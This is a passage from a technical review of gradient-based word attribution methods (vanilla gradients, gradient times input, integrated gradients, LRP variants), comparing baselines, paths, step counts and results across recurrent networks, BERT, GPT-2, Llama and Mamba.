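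$$W(x + m) + (b - Wm) = Wx + b$$

so all predictions and gradients stay the same. But the input that multiplies the gradient is different.

In the toy classifier, "great" is 2 and "dull" is −0.5. If we add 1 to both embeddings and correct for it inside the tanh, the output for the review doesn't change:

$$\tanh(2 - 0.5) = \tanh(3 + 0.5 - 2) = 0.905$$

The scores do change:

| Score | "great", original | "dull", original | "great", shifted | "dull", shifted |
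|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gradient times input | 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.21 | −0.30 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted too | 1.21 | −0.30 | 1.21 | −0.30 |

"Dull" now appears to support the positive class, although both versions classify every review identically.

Kindermans and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, one trained on pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other on the same images shifted to values from −1 to 0. The two networks had identical gradient maps, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was an all-black image, because the value for black shifted with the data, from 0 to −1. This baseline failed when they added a checkered pattern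 to the images instead of a constant, because a uniformly black image no longer matched the shifted background.

The same shift works in a GRU, where the biases $b_r$, $b_u$ and $b_g$ can cancel it at every word. The origin of a word-embedding space has no meaning comparable to a zero pixel value, which often means black. Zero may still be a reasonable baseline for some trained networks, because training does not treat all origins alike. Embeddings and biases usually start near zero, and penalties on large weights pull them back towards it. Even so, the shift argument is a good reason not to take the sign of a small score too seriously.

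A baseline made from word vectors avoids the problem. If we shift the whole embedding table, the unknown-word vector and the average embedding shift with it, whatever the pattern of $m$, so $x_t - x'_t$ stays the same. We can correct gradient times input the same way by multiplying the gradient by $x_t - x'_t$ instead of $x_t$, which estimates the effect of replacing the word with the baseline vector.

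### The path between the baseline and the text

There is usually no word halfway along the path from the zero vector to the embedding of "fun". The network was never trained on such points, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes real reviews. Hao's hand-set networks had this problem, since the scores depended on how the networks responded to scaled-down letters. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that this part of the path distorts scores in large language models, although the scores it tests are norms.

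Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, keep the path closer to real words:

1. Start at the embedding of the word and pick an "anchor" from its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Adjust the anchor's embedding so that every number in it lies between the word's value and the baseline's value. The result is the next point on the path.
3. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points, and end at the baseline.

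*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) proposes a variant that starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and moves each towards its nearest word. The paper reports tests on three Transformers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) with three sets of film reviews. For DistilBERT on SST, one version of the method reduced the average distance from a path point to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229, and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. Enguehard repeated the comparison on the same kinds of model with a mask baseline, and the ordinary straight path did better, with 0.445 against 0.384 for DistilBERT on SST, so the baseline seems to have mattered more than the path.

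Even a path made entirely of real words can produce sentences that nobody would write. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes the same objection about genetic data, where a valid value at every position can still add up to a combination that no one in the data has. Enguehard's solution, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the text intact. By completeness, the signed score of word $t$ is then

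$$S_t = f(x) - f(x_{t \to \text{mask}})$$

before a final rescaling that doesn't change the order of the words. This is just the occlusion score with a mask token in place of the zero vector. Apart from numerical error, the integral adds nothing that a single forward pass per word wouldn't give.

Sequential integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness in most of Enguehard's tests, which used the same three Transformers. This is unsurprising, because the method is a form of occlusion and comprehensiveness is a deletion test. Enguehard did not test ordinary occlusion. Aghababaei and colleagues found that sequential integrated gradients took at least ten times as long as ordinary integrated gradients, and that its only benefit was better comprehensiveness on very short texts.

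*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) changes the path by keeping random segments of a time series at their full values while the rest grows from zero. In the fight-scenes sentence, this could keep "The fight scenes are fun" at full value while "it grows tedious" is scaled up from zero, so the gradients would come from less artificial inputs. On hospital records, TIMING scored 0.366 on the paper's measure of faithfulness and unsigned integrated gradients scored 0.342, each with a spread of 0.021, so the gain is small. The paper does not test the method on text.

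*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the scores over many baselines along the straight path. If the baselines are evenly spread, the gradient at point $\alpha$ gets a weight of $\alpha$, so the least realistic inputs, those near $\alpha = 0$, count least. But a unit that saturates later on the path still responds at those inputs. In the toy classifier, "great" would get 0.45 and "dull" −0.11, close to their gradient times input scores, and 0.57 of the output would be assigned to neither word.

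The results from Sanyal and Ren and from Enguehard are for Transformers only, so they are not a good reason to abandon the straight-line path for a GRU or LSTM.

### The number of steps

With a zero baseline and a single step, integrated gradients uses only the gradient at the input, so it equals gradient times input. Adding steps moves the result towards the full integral, but Bastings and colleagues' BiLSTM results for 100 and 1,000 steps differed by at most 3%.

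The usual check is the completeness gap, which compares the sum of the scores with the change in output that they should add up to:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{\sum_t S_t - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)}{f(x) - f(x')}\right|$$

Sundararajan and colleagues aim for a gap of at most 5%. With five steps, the toy classifier's gap is 14%, largely because the sum takes the gradient at the end of each step, where the tanh is flatter. Taking the gradient at the middle of each of the five steps reduces the gap to about 0.1% with no extra computation.

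A small gap means the sum is accurate, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. When Enguehard raised the number of steps on BERT from 50 to 250, the difference between the two totals fell from 0.304 to 0.055, while comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. Aghababaei and colleagues also found that their deletion results barely changed above 50 steps, although the gap kept shrinking until about 300. As steps are added, the ranking of the words apparently stabilizes well before their exact scores do.

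The gap can also mislead. It becomes huge when the model's output is nearly the same for the review and the baseline, so it helps to check the absolute difference too. Errors in different words can also cancel out, which makes the gap too small. In Sanyal and Ren's method, adding anchors increased the gap because it lengthened the path, so they had to insert points between the existing ones instead. This reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%.

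For a GRU or LSTM, 100 steps is a sensible start, with more for any review whose gap exceeds 5%. If the gap stays large, the output probably rises very steeply somewhere on the path, as it must have in Hao's bracket network.

### Logit or probability

The gradient of a softmax probability takes all the classes into account:

$$\nabla y_c = y_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_k y_k \nabla z_k\Big)$$

Explaining the logit $z_c$ alone ignores the logits of the other classes. Suppose "scenes" raises the positive and negative logits by 1 each, while "fun" raises the positive logit by 0.5 and lowers the negative one by 0.5. An explanation of the positive logit ranks "scenes" first, although that word has no effect on the prediction.

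Poerner and colleagues found that the logit usually worked at least as well as the probability. The main exception was gradient times input on Yelp, where the probability did better on all five networks. The largest gain was on a convolutional network, whose share of hits rose from 0.86 to 0.95. They suggest that training with a two-class softmax does little to keep the evidence for each class separate. A word can make the prediction more positive by lowering the negative logit without changing the positive one. They propose using a single sigmoid output instead, which would make the scores for the two classes exact opposites.

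Bastings and colleagues' BiLSTM had a sigmoid output. Switching between logit and probability made no difference for vanilla gradients or gradient times input, as expected for methods that use a single gradient. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, using the probability instead of the logit lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.78 for a single token on IMDB and from 0.83 to 0.68 for the ordered pair on SST. The likely cause is the factor $y(1-y)$, which gives more weight to points on the path that may be far from the real text.

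The logit gap $z_{pos} - z_{neg}$ avoids both problems because it includes the other class but not the factor $y(1-y)$. With gradient times input, the gap ranks words exactly as the probability does, so the better Yelp results also apply to it. Poerner and colleagues' results don't show whether the gap would help integrated gradients on a network with two softmax outputs.

### Reducing the gradient to one number

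Averaging the derivatives instead of taking their norm did more damage to vanilla gradients than any other setting in Bastings and colleagues' BiLSTM tests:

| Dataset and rule | L2 norm | Mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one token | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| SST, token in context | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| SST, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Toxic comments, one token | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
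| Toxic comments, token in context | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Toxic comments, ordered pair | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The likely cause on SST is that positive and negative derivatives cancel out in the mean. The L1 norm, which has no cancellation, was within 0.01 of the L2 norm on SST and IMDB.

On the toxic comments, the mean was more precise than the norm for two of the three rules, so the norm isn't always better at putting the right word first. But the norm usually placed a single token at or very near the top, with an average rank of 2, compared with 6 for the mean.

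Taking a norm of integrated gradients can also discard useful information. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models rely less on superficial cues, computes integrated gradients for the probability of the true class with a zero baseline, then takes the L2 norm of each word's scores. It treats the highest-scoring words as cues to remove. These can therefore include words that count strongly against the true class as well as words that support it.

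### What to state with the scores

Anyone who publishes such scores should state:

- the class and the output they explain (one logit, the logit gap or the probability);
- how they reduced each gradient to one number, and whether the sign survived;
- whether they multiplied by the embedding or by its difference from a baseline;
- the baseline, and the network's output for it at the length of the text;
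- for integrated gradients, the path, the number of steps and the typical and largest completeness gaps;
- for a deletion test, what replaced the deleted words.

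## Does the ranking hold for Transformers and newer recurrent models?

Most of the evidence against vanilla gradients comes from recurrent networks with one or two layers. In a planted-token test, gradient times input and integrated gradients did better than vanilla gradients on a BiLSTM, but vanilla gradients did far better than both on BERT, a widely used Transformer. The ranking changes again on Llama, a family of large language models, so a result for one architecture does not reliably predict the result for another.

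### BERT reverses the order

Each layer of a Transformer updates every word's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the whole text, rather than passing a hidden state from word to word. The network computes these attention weights from the words.

Bastings and colleagues planted the same rules in the same data for BERT as for their BiLSTM. BERT learned them just as well, with at least 99.7% accuracy on the texts with planted tokens. Its precision scores, with integrated gradients explaining the logit from a baseline of mask tokens, were:

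| Dataset and rule | Vanilla gradient (L2 norm) | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| SST, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SST, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| IMDB, one token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Toxic comments, one token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
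| Toxic comments, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Toxic comments, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Gradient times input found a single decisive token every time on the BiLSTM, but on BERT it missed the token in 41% to 71% of texts. Vanilla gradients found both tokens of a two-token rule almost every time on BERT, whereas on the BiLSTM they typically found one. This result depends on scoring each token by the norm of its gradient. Scoring by the mean of the derivatives instead gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT.

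The disagreement also shows up in ordinary reviews. In one SST sentence, the L2 norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. These heatmaps don't show whether BERT relies on actors' names.

The planted-token test is lenient on unsigned scores, so vanilla gradients might do worse on BERT when reviews mix praise and criticism. But the test was just as lenient with the BiLSTM, so its leniency can't explain the reversal.

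Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections may be one reason. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct route past the layer and could make it less noisy. They did not test this, and it can explain at most half of the result. A less noisy gradient should also help gradient times input, which uses the same gradient. That method got worse, so something must go wrong when it multiplies the gradient by the input.

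### Why multiplying by the embedding can fail in a Transformer

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, blame two components, layer normalisation and attention. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that when gradient times input passes backwards through this step, the total score shrinks to

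$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $R$ is the product of a number and its derivative. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total is left.

Doubling or halving all the numbers in $x$ hardly changes $y$. Gradient times input uses the effect of shrinking a vector slightly to estimate the effect of shrinking it to zero, so here its estimate is close to zero. The gradient can still have a large L2 norm, but it is almost perpendicular to the vector, so the terms of the dot product nearly cancel.

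BERT normalises each token's vector before its first layer, which could well be why gradient times input failed on the planted tokens. Neither paper tests this, but another result from Bastings and colleagues fits it. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient times input on all nine datasets, whether it explained the logit or the probability. We would expect this if BERT's output stayed constant along nearly the whole path between the baseline and the input. The gradients on the path would then be scaled-up copies of the gradient at the input, and the output would change only very close to zero, where even 1,000 evenly spaced steps can miss the change. With a baseline of mask tokens, the vectors change direction as well as length along the path, and integrated gradients did better than with the zero baseline on seven datasets and equally well on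 two.

Attention causes a different problem because the weights $p_{ij}$ in its output, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, also depend on the words. As with a gate that multiplies a signal, the gradient includes terms for both the vectors and the weights, so the scores no longer add up to the output.

Ali and colleagues repair both components by changing only the backward pass:

1. Run the network forward as usual, so that the prediction stays the same.
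2. In the backward pass, treat every attention weight and every standard deviation as a fixed number.
3. Multiply the resulting gradient by the embedding and add up the products.

This is a form of LRP, and it resembles the version that treats an LSTM's gates as fixed. To test it, they started with a text made entirely of unknown-word tokens and restored the real tokens in order from highest score to lowest. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, and a larger area is better.

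| Scoring | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| With standard deviations fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the normalisation. Unmodified gradient times input still did much better than random scoring, so it doesn't fail on every Transformer as badly as it did on the planted tokens. The comparison did not include vanilla gradients or integrated gradients.

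### Large language models

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared vanilla gradients and gradient times input on six Transformers. They used about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and explained the difference between the two logits. A method scored a hit if at least one of its two top tokens belonged to the verb's subject. For vanilla gradients, they tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported the better one. The share of hits, counting only correct predictions, was:

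| Model | Random | Vanilla gradient | Gradient times input | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.080 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.775 |
| BERT large | 0.080 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.277 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.241 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.885 |

Vanilla gradients did much better than gradient times input on BERT and GPT-2, but worse on both Llama models. Neither method is much use on Llama, where vanilla gradients barely beat random scoring.

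AttnLRP is also gradient times input with a modified backward pass. It treats the normalisation's scale as fixed, but splits the credit for each attention product equally between the weight and the vector. On Llama, this more than doubled the share of hits. On GPT-2, treating the attention weights as fixed worked better, giving 0.738 on the small model and 0.823 on the large one. Arras, Puri and colleagues can't yet explain why the model families differ so much. Their test has the same weakness as all such grammar tests, because it treats the subject as the right answer when a model may also use other words.

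They left out integrated gradients on purpose because its results depend on the baseline and the number of steps, and in normal use nobody has the correct attributions needed to tune these. That is a fair objection, although the completeness gap does help in choosing the number of steps.

Another recent comparison, by Huang and Chan, used Llama and Mistral models, with IMDB among the datasets. When every method kept the same expected share of words, gradient times input was the only method in the top three on both models for how well the kept words preserved the prediction. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average for how much removing high-scoring words changed the prediction. They suggest that gradient times input picks out the few most important words well but covers the rest of the evidence less well.

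Some researchers judge attribution scores by how useful they are. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients with only five steps to find the three tokens that most pushed the model towards a good answer and the three that most pushed it towards a bad one. They then masked these tokens and used the effects to build vectors that shift the model's internal states. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 34.15% to 47.37%. Better answers are only indirect evidence that the scores were faithful. More directly, removing the tokens with the most negative scores increased the model's preference for the good answer, and removing those with the most positive scores reduced it, so the signs of the scores were informative even with five steps.

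Nguyen and colleagues chose integrated gradients over vanilla gradients partly because they mistakenly believe that vanilla gradients lack implementation invariance. Their other reason, saturation, is sound.

The modified versions of gradient times input are now in practical use. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), for instance, uses one to trace the failures of large language models back through their hidden states.

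### Mamba and other recurrent models

Mamba is a recurrent architecture that can compete with Transformers as a language model. The core of each layer is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, like the update gate of a GRU, and $B_t$ controls how much new input is added. Both depend only on the layer's input, whereas a GRU's gates also depend on the previous state. There is also no tanh between one state and the next. If $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ were constants, this part of the network would be linear, and gradient times input would correctly attribute its output to its inputs.

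Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, show that gradient times input goes wrong in three places:

- The activation function is $x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$ its output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18.
- $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so the gradient adds credit for changing them to the credit for the signal itself.
- Each block multiplies the recurrent output by a gate computed from the same input. Gradient times input counts this product twice.

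A GRU has similar products, but the sentiment classifiers in earlier sections have few layers. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025, *LaTIM*), so errors can build up in many more places.

MambaLRP treats the sigmoid in the activation function and the three matrices as fixed, halves the credit at the gate, and then computes gradient times input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on Mamba models fine-tuned for SST. They masked words from the lowest score up and from the highest score down, and measured the area between the two curves of the predicted class's logit. A larger area is better. The results for the smallest and largest models were:

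| Scoring | 130 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.012 | 0.007 |
| Gradient times input | 0.078 | −0.043 |
| Integrated gradients (30 steps) | 0.857 | 0.322 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 1.157 |

Gradient times input did about as badly as random scoring, although it had worked well on small GRUs and LSTMs. Integrated gradients did much better but took about 29 times as long on the smaller model, while MambaLRP was slightly faster than gradient times input. The study did not test vanilla gradients, but it did test SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients on the smaller model (1.377) but did worse than random scoring on the larger one (−0.675).

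The rule that treats the input-dependent matrices as fixed mattered most. Without it, MambaLRP's score on the small model fell from 1.978 to 0.577, below that of integrated gradients. Giving all the credit to the signal at the block's gate scored 1.577, which was worse than sharing the credit equally. On the BiLSTM that Arras, Osman and colleagues tested, however, the only gate rule that worked well gave all the credit to the signal. So the best way to repair gradient times input differs between these two gated recurrent architectures.

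Pitorro and Treviso give a reason to be careful with MambaLRP as well. They trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so that each copied token should depend on its original. MambaLRP scored 0.40 at separating the right token pairs from the wrong ones, below the 0.5 expected from random scoring. Their own method, LaTIM, which splits each layer's output into contributions from individual tokens, scored 0.88. In a German–English translation test, however, MambaLRP had a lower error than the version of LaTIM that combines all layers (0.50 against 0.68 on the smaller model). LaTIM did better only when it used scores from its best single layer, with an error of 0.46.

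The newest work on this family, *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), deals with images. Its method measures contributions relative to a reference input, as integrated gradients does, but uses separate rules for the recurrent memory and the normalisation. In tests that replaced high-scoring pixels with the mean colour, the method beat both MambaLRP and integrated gradients with the same references on two sizes of a Mamba-based image classifier.

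There is less evidence for RWKV and xLSTM, two other recent recurrent architectures. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rule for gates to also work for RWKV, Pitorro and Treviso say that LaTIM could handle one of the layers used in xLSTM, and Arras, Puri and colleagues suggest extending their verb test to xLSTM. None of them ran these experiments.
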